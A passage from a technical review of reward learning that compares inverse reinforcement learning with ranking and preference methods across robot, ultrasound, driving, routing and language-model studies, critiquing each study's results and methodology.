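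They tested TROFI on 12 standard data sets from three simulated robots, with five training runs on each. They ranked the trajectories by true return, as a stand-in for human judgement. Averaging their normalised scores over the 12 data sets gives:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TROFI | 84.8 |
| Same offline algorithm with the true reward | 82.7 |
| ORIL (adversarial reward learning) | 67.2 |
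| DWBC (selective copying) | 56.8 |
| Copying all the data | 48.6 |
| Same offline algorithm with a constant reward | 36.4 |

TROFI's comparison with ORIL and DWBC is also unequal, but in a different way from T-REX's comparison. TROFI received rankings, while ORIL and DWBC received examples of expert behaviour, which TROFI doesn't need. None of the competing methods was MaxEnt IRL in its original form.

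TROFI's lead over the true reward depends on how the researchers chose the number of ranked trajectories. They ranked 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of each data set and reported the best of the four results. Using the same percentage for every data set gives averages between 80.0 and 82.3, slightly below the true reward's 82.7. More importantly, ranking 5% worked nearly as well as ranking everything, and for one of the Hopper data sets that meant ranking only ten trajectories.

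A learned reward can produce a better policy than the true one on a particular data set. Sestini and colleagues found that the offline algorithm estimated future returns more accurately with some learned rewards. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one also improved performance, although rescaling should not change which policy is best. A policy's performance therefore reflects how easily the algorithm can use the reward as well as how accurate the reward is.

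Mistakes in the ranking also lowered TROFI's scores only slightly. Swapping the positions of 20% of the ranked trajectories reduced its score from 92.5 to 90.0 on one HalfCheetah data set, and from 34.5 to 33.8 in a three-dimensional game. The game is a weak test, because the same offline algorithm scored 33.1 there with a constant reward. On a set of robot-hand tasks, both TROFI and the offline algorithm with the true reward did far worse than simple copying, which suggests that the learned reward was not the main problem.

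### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Demonstrations and comparisons each have gaps, so using both seems likely to help. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined them on Atari games in the usual order, demonstrations first and then comparisons, with 3,400 comparisons per game. Brown and colleagues note that the agents beat their best demonstration in only three of nine games, though those demonstrations were much better than the ones T-REX used.

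Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, instead fit a reward to both kinds of data at once. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as a trajectory that beats everything the learning agent has tried so far. Leaving out any rankings among the demonstrations, a demonstration $\tau$ has probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal D_{\text{agent}}}e^{\beta R(\tau')}},$$

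where $\mathcal D_{\text{agent}}$ contains the agent's own trajectories. This looks like MaxEnt IRL with a shorter list of alternatives. If a machine had tried routes B and C once each, LEOPARD would give a demonstration of route A a probability of 0.665 when $\beta=1$, the same as MaxEnt IRL. Ordinary comparisons enter the same loss in Bradley–Terry form. The agent then practises on the fitted reward, and its new trajectories join the list. One weakness is that the assumption becomes false if the agent ever does better than the demonstrator.

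The researchers simulated all the feedback. They drew noisy comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model using the true reward, and took demonstrations from agents trained on that reward. The table gives final scores on four tasks, averaged over 16 runs per entry. Where LEOPARD used both kinds of data, it received half as much of each. For deep MaxEnt IRL, the table shows the best of four training settings.

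| Method and data | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Deep MaxEnt IRL, demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Deep MaxEnt IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Using both demonstrations and comparisons didn't clearly beat using the better of the two alone. The combination did better on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but each difference was smaller than its standard error. Demonstrations alone did better on Lunar Lander and Ant, though not decisively. The combination was more useful for reducing the risk of choosing the wrong kind of data. On Cliff Walking, where comparisons alone failed, it did about as well as demonstrations alone.

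The usual approach, deep MaxEnt IRL followed by comparisons, scored lower on every task than deep MaxEnt IRL with demonstrations alone, and far lower on three of them. This may be partly because it had only half as many demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins suggest that an algorithm trained in stages can forget what it learned from the demonstrations, whereas LEOPARD keeps using all the data.

LEOPARD had some advantages over the other methods. The researchers chose amounts of feedback that let it perform moderately well, and they gave it rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use. The Cliff Walking scores leave out runs with extremely low rewards, including 2 of the 16 runs for LEOPARD with both kinds of data and 7 of the 16 behind the recipe's score of 1.

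Adding deliberately bad demonstrations had mixed effects. With good and bad demonstrations but no comparisons, LEOPARD achieved the best Cliff Walking score, 883, but its score fell to 2,870 on Half Cheetah and 754 on Ant. A bad demonstration rules out one kind of failure, which is useful when the main danger is walking off a cliff but helps less with a running robot, which can fail in many other ways.

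## Studies with human demonstrators and human raters

In studies with people, researchers have no true reward to compare the learned reward with. They can instead ask people to rate the behaviour that the learned reward produces, or check how well it predicts what people do. In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to compare MaxEnt IRL with a ranking method on the same demonstrations.

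An ultrasound operator searches for a clear view by sliding and pressing the probe, so much of a recording can consist of poor images. MaxEnt IRL may give these images a high reward, because it rewards whatever the demonstrator sees more often than the model would otherwise predict.

### Presuming that later is better

Burke and colleagues' method, temporal ranking, takes two moments from the same demonstration and labels the later one as better, so it needs no judge. The reward is then fitted to these labels with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for some wrong labels, so the fitted reward can dip where the demonstrator went off course. T-REX instead ranks whole trajectories against each other.

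The first tests used simulated grids, each with a target in an unknown place. For each of 100 versions of the grid, the method inferred a reward from five demonstrations, and value iteration turned that reward into a policy. In one experiment the demonstrator knew where the target was and went straight there, while in the other it had to explore first. The table gives average returns, with the last column showing those of an earlier method that assumes reward increases linearly over the course of a demonstration.

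| Demonstrations | Temporal ranking | MaxEnt IRL | Straight-line reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.51 | 9.58 | 7.39 |
| Searching | 7.42 | 3.31 | 2.77 |

Temporal ranking and MaxEnt IRL did equally well with direct demonstrations. Five demonstrations were evidently enough for MaxEnt IRL on this grid, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain its drop to 3.31. The searching demonstrators often passed through worthless squares, and MaxEnt IRL gave those squares high rewards.

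### A courier who is still looking for the best route

For example, suppose a new courier choosing among the three routes takes A on 20 mornings, B on 50 and C on 30, because it takes a while to find the river. MaxEnt IRL assigns B a reward higher than A's by $\log(50/20)$, or 0.92, and C a reward higher than A's by $\log(30/20)$, or 0.41. A's true reward is 1 higher than B's and 2 higher than C's. A machine that optimised the fitted reward would take B every day.

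Temporal ranking also uses the order of the mornings. Suppose the courier's record looks like this:

| Route | First 50 mornings | Last 50 mornings | Log of last over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 2.20 |
| B | 23 | 27 | 0.16 |
| C | 25 | 5 | −1.61 |

We can pair every early morning with every late one and label the late one as better. Route A is the late ride and B the early one in 18 × 23 = 414 pairs, while B is the late ride and A the early one in 27 × 2 = 54. The fitted gap between A and B is therefore $\log(414/54)$, or 2.04. The same calculation puts B above C by 1.77. These gaps are the differences between the numbers in the last column.

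Temporal ranking therefore gets the order right but not the sizes of the gaps, which measure how quickly the courier's habits changed. A faster learner with the same preferences would produce larger gaps, and an experienced courier who takes the routes in the same proportions all year would produce gaps of zero. MaxEnt IRL works well for the experienced courier and badly for the beginner, while the reverse is true of temporal ranking.

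Comparing moments within a single ride also presumes that later moments are better than earlier ones, which is true only on route A. On route B the quiet street (+1) comes before the main road (0), and on route C it comes before the hill (−1), so the labels would be wrong on both. The presumption suits tasks in which the demonstrator stops after reaching something good, such as a scan that ends on a clear image.

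### The ultrasound trials

For the robot study, Burke and colleagues hid a lump of Blu Tack, about 30 by 20 millimetres, in a soft container of ultrasound gel. A demonstrator guided the robot's arm by hand ten times, watching only the ultrasound monitor. The recordings contained about 5,000 images.

The researchers also collected 5,000 human comparisons of these images and used them to fit a rating to each image. They used the ratings only to evaluate the learned rewards. The temporal-ranking reward, which was trained on the order of the images, agreed strongly with the human ranking, while the MaxEnt rewards did not.

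The robot then searched for the lump by itself, 15 times with each reward. Both rewards used the same compressed description of the images and the same search procedure. A trial lasted about five minutes and ended when the probe settled or after 350 images. The final images had an average rating of 0.254 with temporal ranking and 0.119 with MaxEnt IRL. The standard deviations were 0.079 and 0.198, so the difference is about two and a half standard errors. With the MaxEnt reward, the robot missed the lump more often, and when it found the lump, the view tended to be off-centre.

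This is good evidence that temporal ranking suits the task, but weaker evidence about why MaxEnt IRL failed, for reasons Burke and colleagues acknowledge. Temporal ranking trained on 50,000 pairs of images, whereas MaxEnt IRL treats each demonstration as one data point and so had only ten, which is very few for learning a reward from images. The grid experiment doesn't have this problem, because its states were simple positions and MaxEnt IRL did well there with five direct demonstrations. Direct scans would have provided the same check for the robot, but a person can't make them without seeing the lump.

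They also fitted all the rewards without policy search, partly because trial and error with a robot raises safety concerns. This does not affect temporal ranking, but MaxEnt IRL normally relies on finding a policy for each candidate reward, so the robot study tested a reduced version of MaxEnt IRL.

The ratings of the final images are predictions from a model fitted to the human comparisons. Temporal ranking builds on the same kind of model, which could favour it slightly, though the missed lumps are visible in the images regardless of the ratings. The study also omits an obvious test, training a robot on the 5,000 human comparisons. It therefore shows that ranking can learn more from a search than MaxEnt IRL does, but not how useful the human comparisons would have been for training.

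Temporal ranking depends heavily on its other assumptions. In most versions, the researchers first compressed the images so that similar ones would get similar rewards. When they trained a network without this step, its reward simply rose throughout each recording, in effect tracking elapsed time.

### Drivers who want a more careful car

Beginners' behaviour differs from their preferences because they lack knowledge. The same gap is more surprising in driving, since most drivers have years of practice. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. The students later returned as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. Nobody told them that one of the styles was their own.

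The researchers disguised each student's own driving by changing the scenery and the order of the tasks, and by smoothing out the wobbles caused by an oversensitive steering wheel. After riding with every style on a task, the students rated each one for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

On at least one of the four tasks, 9 of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own. On average, the students wanted the car to drive more defensively than they did (p = 0.012). This p-value overstates the evidence somewhat, because the test counted each student's choices on different tasks as separate observations. The effect was significant on two of the four tasks, and on one task the average student chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own.

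The students' beliefs about how they drove predicted their preferences much better than their actual driving did. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to recognise their own driving.

MaxEnt IRL applied to the first session would have fitted the trade-offs these students made while driving, such as how much distance to give up for speed. The fitted reward might describe a driver accurately and still be wrong for a passenger. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when somebody else was in control. More recordings of driving would not correct this mismatch, since a driver can't demonstrate what it is like to be driven. Asking people whether they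 want a car that drives as they do would not help either, because most would presumably say yes and have the wrong style in mind. The students' preferences only became clear when they rated rides they had just experienced.

The study's simulator did not move, so passengers may have misjudged speed. The students had only four styles to choose from, so they could pick the best of these but not their ideal style. Some would also have picked a style other than their own simply because ratings are noisy.

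*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study of how cars position themselves within a lane, also found that only some participants wanted a car that drove like them. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and people again misjudged which style was theirs. Only 47% said they clearly noticed differences between the styles, while 50% noticed them partly and 3% not at all. More than half the participants were therefore comparing rides they could not clearly tell apart, and such answers carry little information about a reward.

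*MAVERIC* (2023) uses behaviour as a starting point instead of a target. Its goal was a car whose style could be adjusted relative to the user's own, for example to be somewhat more cautious. It also cites an experiment in which passengers trusted a defensive style more.

### One demonstration and fifteen questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, also start from behaviour and then correct it, but they learn the correction from comparisons. Their method, DemPref, keeps a probability for every possible set of reward weights $w$. A demonstration $\tau$ sets the initial probabilities,

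$$b(w)\propto e^{\beta\,w\cdot\phi(\tau)},$$

and each answer to a preference question then updates them by Bayes' rule. The weight vector has a length of at most 1, which keeps the reward from growing without limit.

This formula resembles MaxEnt IRL but leaves out the partition function, which depends on $w$. The initial probabilities therefore depend only on what the demonstration contains, not on the alternatives. If the courier demonstrates route A, which has one hill and one river, both features get equal credit. With the partition function, the river would get more credit, since two of the three routes have a hill and only one has the river. Asking the courier to compare routes can correct this error, since a preference for B over C indicates that hills are bad.

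In the main user study, 15 people taught a robot arm to reach towards a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person taught Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. Bayesian IRL assumes the same kind of noisy demonstrator as MaxEnt IRL. Bıyık and colleagues had chosen these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated teacher. They then trained the robot on each learned reward and tested it with the block and goal in new positions.

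People thought the DemPref robot did the task better than the robot trained by IRL, and more of them would choose the DemPref system again. The first report of the study, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), gives p = 0.0201 for both results. The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the tests the block was closer than it had been in training, so staying away from the block scored higher than reaching the goal.

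Part of the problem was the keyboard that people used to steer the arm. One participant wrote of having "a hard time controlling the robot". Five clumsy demonstrations are much less useful than five from a simulated expert, so the two systems were no longer equally matched once real people used them. The result is fair for robot arms, which are hard to steer, but it is a poor guide to tasks that people do well. The missing partition function may also have worsened the IRL system's results, if that system used the same formula as DemPref's first step.

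More demonstrations do not always help. In simulations of the same reaching task, DemPref learned faster from one demonstration than from three, because the demonstrations were poor and three of them led it to assign more probability to the wrong weights. Still, with one demonstration it learned as much from 10 questions as it did from 20 to 35 questions with none, depending on the task.

The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so a participant spent around 11 minutes waiting for 15 questions. People did not find DemPref easier to use than IRL (p = 0.297). Some questions were also hard to answer, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to the rule for choosing them. The rule favored pairs of movements for which the robot could not predict the person's answer. Two identical movements fit that rule perfectly, but the person can only pick between them at random, so the answer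 reveals nothing about what they prefer.

They replaced the rule with one that maximises the information gained:

$$H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot had the correct weights, because the person finds the choice hard. For two identical movements, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Suppose instead that a machine assigns equal probability to −1 and +1 for the courier's steep weight, and the courier has to choose between routes B and C. Both answers are equally likely under the machine's estimate, but given the true weight, one answer would be 73% likely. The gain is 0.16 bits, and it would be larger for a courier with stronger feelings about hills.

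Bıyık and colleagues tested the new rule with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which was which. Participants found the new rule's questions significantly easier on all three tasks, and on the simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The choice of pairs therefore considerably affects how much a ranking method learns from people.

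### Taxi drivers

Records of behaviour work much better when people know the task well and have settled habits, as taxi drivers do. Ziebart and colleagues trained their 2008 model on roughly 1,850 taxi trips and tested it on 7,403. Given each trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the real route's distance on 53.0% of trips, while the fastest route by speed limit and distance did so on 43.1%. The drivers evidently cared about more than time, and MaxEnt IRL captured some of their other preferences. It also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes with many short streets.

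A model can accurately predict a driver's route without that route being a good one to recommend. The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), tests predictions because, it says, the quality of recommendations is difficult to assess. It argues for recommending taxi drivers' routes because the drivers are experts. The authors think ordinary drivers choose less efficient routes.

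The same paper reports a small survey of stated preferences, in which 21 students chose among labelled routes on four maps while imagining six situations, such as the morning rush hour or fresh snow. On the most familiar map, no route ever got more than 8 of the 21 votes. Only six students made the same choice in every situation. Google Maps and Microsoft MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students chose in any situation.

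A single reward for all drivers can therefore only describe an average. This limits both methods, since pooled rankings from these students would also be averages. The survey shows how comparisons could help, because a researcher can ask one person about snow and rush hour on the same afternoon, whereas GPS data on driving in snow can be collected only when it snows. Nobody fitted one reward to the survey answers and another to the same students' trips, which would have directly tested whether the two methods agree.

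### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to a far larger road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), using an MDP with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million later ones, all from a two-week period. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which are separate adjustments for individual road links.

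The headline result, which Rawat and Rust describe in similar terms, is a gain of 16% to 24% in route quality. Quality here means the share of recommended routes that exactly match the route the person took, from start to finish. The percentages are relative gains. For car trips worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a gain of about 16%. The 24% gain was for mopeds and scooters, for which the researchers had data in only some regions.

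Exact matching is a strict test because the average car trip in the data crosses about 100 road segments, and a route fails if it swaps even one street for an equally good parallel one. The overlap between the predicted and actual routes, a more lenient measure, rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%.

Results for nine metropolitan areas show where the gain came from:

| Method | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
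|---|---|---|
| Fastest predicted route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| MaxEnt IRL, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| MaxEnt IRL, neural network and link adjustments | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, neural network and link adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

RHIP, the researchers' generalisation of MaxEnt IRL, uses soft values for a limited number of steps, ten in the best version, and beyond that assumes the traveller takes the single best route. It trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many nearby options and simplifying the rest. The evidence for that is thin, because RHIP's lead over the next-best method was about 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers). The richer reward made much more difference than the choice of algorithm.

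The link adjustments often reflect something other than drivers' preferences, such as errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed and drivers used the road anyway. The model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the error, which makes for better directions. The fitted rewards also did worse outside the regions where they had been trained.

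The trips come from people using the app's navigation, and many were presumably following a route it had suggested. If so, an exact match partly measures agreement with earlier recommendations. This may have helped the baseline more than the new method, if those recommendations resembled the baseline's routes. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. They don't report asking travellers whether they preferred the new routes, though the driving-style studies give a reason to do so.

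Collecting rankings on this scale would be very hard. At four seconds each, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors with short clips, 110 million comparisons would take about 122,000 hours, or roughly 60 years of full-time work for one person. Comparing two routes across a city takes longer than comparing two short clips. The judges would also need local knowledge. Someone who had never been to Nottingham would look at the map and reject the road with the gate. The routes of drivers who pass it every day correct that mistake without any extra labelling.

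A smaller set of comparisons could still be useful. The linear version of the reward has only 3,900 parameters worldwide, and it can express many of the trade-offs that matter to travellers, such as time against road type. Asking some travellers to choose between the old and new recommendations for trips they know would test whether they prefer the ones that match people's driving more closely.

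## Tests on language models: values inferred from actions and utilities from stated choices

Researchers can easily collect both actions and stated choices from a language model. To infer a reward from actions, they describe a simulated world in text, ask the model for one move at a time and fit a reward function to the moves. To infer utilities from stated choices, they describe two outcomes and ask which the model prefers. In both cases they can repeat a question thousands of times without the model remembering its earlier answers, which is impossible with people.

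No published study appears to have fitted both a full MaxEnt IRL reward and ranking utilities to the same language model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) comes closest. It fits the same utility function to each model twice, once from its play in games and once from its answers to choice tests. Other studies use only actions or only stated choices.

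### Moves on a grid

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent's position, the key and the door together give 142 possible states. At each step the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions.

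They then fitted a number $g(s)$ to each state so as to predict the moves:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'}e^{g(T(s,a'))}},$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Okcu and colleagues call this one-step MaxEnt IRL. The full method, as Rawat and Rust describe it, solves for the soft values and computes visitation frequencies at every iteration. The one-step version skips both calculations because it scores the next state directly, without working out what comes after it.

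The score therefore acts as a soft value, not a reward. For the first stretches of the courier's routes A, B and C it would be 2, 1 and 0, up to a shared constant. An analyst could recover a reward by subtracting the soft value of the state's own successors,

$$R(s')=g(s')-\gamma\log\sum_{a'}e^{g(T(s',a'))},$$

which for the hill is 2 − 3 = −1 if the riverside path scores 3. But the courier has no choice after the first turning, so the data say nothing about the path's score. Okcu and colleagues stop at $g$ and treat only the order of the available next states as meaningful.

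They computed $g$ as a weighted sum of the language model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. They fitted the weights once to moves the model had to make before any reasoning, and once to moves it made after reasoning. In states left out of the fit, the scores predicted 29.2% of the moves without reasoning and 45.2% of the moves after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the first two figures directly, because the moves without reasoning were much less evenly spread over the four directions. For instance, if 40% of those moves went right, always guessing "right" would predict more of them than the fitted scores did.

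A control experiment on a four-room grid helps explain the low accuracy. When the researchers replaced the model's own moves with those of a shortest-path planner, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations and the formula can evidently represent a sensible ordering of states, but the model's own moves don't follow any such ordering closely. Those moves could vary because of random sampling, ties between equally short routes, or mistakes.

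With an accuracy of 45%, $g$ is a weak summary of what the model tends to do and cannot support a claim about what it values. The fit also treats mistakes as preferences. In three cases the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. Such a move leaves the agent where it is, so the fit counts it as a preference for staying put.

Okcu and colleagues mainly use the scores to measure how much value a move loses relative to the best move for the state they decode from the activations. This loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded state became less precise. The two figures come from separate fits, so part of the fall may be due to a difference in scale.

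### Choices between described outcomes

Work on stated choices often follows *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits utilities with a Thurstonian model. This model resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and it gives each outcome's utility a variance as well as a mean.

One of its experiments connects stated utilities to the values in an MDP. It uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. A starting state might lead to the better final state 70% of the time. If the final states have utilities of 10 and 0, a model that values starting states by where they lead should give that one a utility of 7. In some cases, a value function of this kind fitted the models' stated utilities well.

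This result is a reason to be careful about using stated utilities as rewards. If asked how good it is to be on the hill, the courier might answer 2, because the river comes next. Adding that 2 to the river's 3 would count the river twice and give route A a return of 5 instead of 2.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated utilities affect what a model does. They asked seven language models to choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. They fitted separate utilities for each model and domain. On pairs left out of the fit, the utilities predicted the choice correctly 94.4% of the time on average, with a minimum of 88.9%.

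The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome. The main test used 8,400 pairs of prompts.

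| First text compared with second | First text wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for extra effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas appeals for effort improved it in 25. Larger differences in utility didn't help either. Texts written for high-utility outcomes did no better than texts from the plain competition prompt. The models had room to improve, because the appeals for effort easily beat that same prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

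A reward fitted to this writing would therefore give the promised outcomes a weight close to zero, while utilities fitted to the same models' choices rank those outcomes clearly. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that utilities from stated choices do not act as incentives. The evidence is strong for these tasks, although the interval does not rule out a small effect.

The appeals for effort are a less convincing comparison because they made the essays 17 words longer and the incident reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The models may also have treated the appeal as an instruction about what the user wanted, whereas a promised outcome contains no such instruction.

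The models might also have recognised the competition as fictional. A reply to this objection under *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, points out that harmful outcomes changed the models' behaviour in the same prompts and that their reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is not decisive, because training models to avoid harm could affect what they write even in an obvious fiction.

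Behaviour closer to the original questions may be easier to predict. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The seven models did not include the latest frontier systems.

### One utility function, fitted to tests and to games

Abels and colleagues tested three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. In the public goods game, a contributed token benefits the pair but costs the contributor. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Choices also changed an environmental score that paid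 no money.

The utility of an outcome depends on the model's own money $X$, the partner's money $Y$ and the environmental score $E$:

$$U=\tfrac{1}{10}\Big\{\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\Big\}.$$

The absolute values of the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to 1, and $\theta_a$ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner.

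To infer these weights from play, the researchers also had to model planning and mistakes. Suppose every contributed token returns 0.6 to each player, and the partner copies the model's previous move. In the first of two rounds, the model loses 0.4 by contributing a token, but gains 0.6 in the second round because the partner contributes one more token. A selfish player who plans ahead will therefore contribute. A short-sighted player who cares equally about both players will contribute too, since the partner's gain of 0.6 outweighs the loss of 0.4. An analyst who wrongly assumed short-sightedness would mistake the selfish planner for an altruist. The analyst could tell them apart by the final round, when only the altruist still contributes.

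Abels and colleagues therefore fit the preferences together with five features of decision-making: a discount factor, a precision $\beta$, a tendency to repeat the last move, a probability $\omega$ of looking only one round ahead, and a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing at random. The probability of an action is

$$P(a)=\frac{\epsilon}{11}+(1-\epsilon)\big[\omega\,P_{\text{short}}(a)+(1-\omega)\,P_{\text{long}}(a)\big],$$

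where $P_{\text{long}}$ and $P_{\text{short}}$ are Boltzmann choices with and without planning, adjusted for repetition, and 11 is the number of possible moves. This is a relative of MaxEnt IRL, except that planning uses the ordinary maximum over later actions instead of the soft one. The researchers estimate a probability distribution over all the parameters, so uncertainty about planning carries over into the preferences.

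The choice tests came from 15 instruments, ten of which are established in research on people. The tests included dividing money with another person and trading off money against environmental benefits. These decisions have no later rounds, so the fitted model keeps only the parameters for precision and random choice. With two options and no random choices, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

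When the models received no instructions about what to value, the tests and games gave very different estimates. All three models weighted their own and the partner's money about equally in the tests, but put almost all of that weight on their own money in every game. The environmental weight was also much higher in the tests than in the games, while the weight on equality was close to zero in both.

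The researchers then used the utilities from the tests to predict the final round of each game, where planning has no role. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games, so poor planning over several rounds can't explain the whole gap.

In a second experiment, prompts told each model what to value, using 23 profiles with known target weights. The fitted weights broadly followed the targets, with correlations across all weights of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. Individual estimates could be far off. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.945 in the tests and 0.985 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

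Fitting preferences and decision-making together gave better predictions of new scenarios within each game than assuming the instructed preferences and fitting only the decision-making, or assuming a near-perfect planner and fitting only the preferences. Both parts therefore help describe the models' behaviour, although Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not separate them uniquely.

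Without refitting, a model fitted to one game also generally predicted the chosen move in another at least as accurately as a near-perfect planner that had the instructed preferences. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's moves in the common-pool game, and predictions of Muse's moves in the public goods game from a model fitted to the common-pool game. Models fitted to the collective-risk game best predicted moves in the other two.

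Weights from one game generally predicted choices in another game better than weights from the tests did, especially for money and the environment. For altruism, the two did about equally well. The main results don't measure the size of the advantage because they don't score both kinds of weights on the same predictions. The games also share a format, and the transferred fits include habits, such as repeating a move, that one-off tests cannot reveal. Some of the advantage may come from these similarities rather than from better knowledge of preferences.

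### Reconstructing a training reward

Some researchers ask the narrower question of whether a language model's outputs reveal the reward used to train it. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward to people's comparisons and then trains the model to score well on it. In an experiment, researchers can choose the reward themselves and compare it with the one they infer from the outputs.

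Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original model and fitted a second reward function to score the non-toxic outputs higher. If $x$ is the non-toxic output's score minus the toxic output's score, the loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when it is negative.

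The method is called maximum-margin IRL, but it ranks pairs, because each term in the loss compares two outputs. It orders the outputs by which model produced them, much as D-REX ranks by the amount of noise. As with noiseless rankings, the loss does not determine the reward's scale.

The reconstructed rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, slightly better than the reward used in training. A perfect copy of the training reward would make the same mistakes, so these figures do not measure how faithfully that reward was reconstructed.

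Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model is a weak test because even the original reward only reduced this probability from 23.7% to 22.2%.

Among 60 reconstructed rewards saved during one fit, eight classified toxicity about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalised toxic text or rewarded harmless text. The model had been trained with one fixed reward, so this variety reflects what the data leave undetermined. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see it as a strength that reflects different human preferences.

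Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, use pairs of the same kind and compare a maximum-margin loss with one they call maximum-entropy:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta/\tau}}{e^{\Delta/\tau}+1},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with no sum over every reply the model could have written, so the method is preference ranking under another name.

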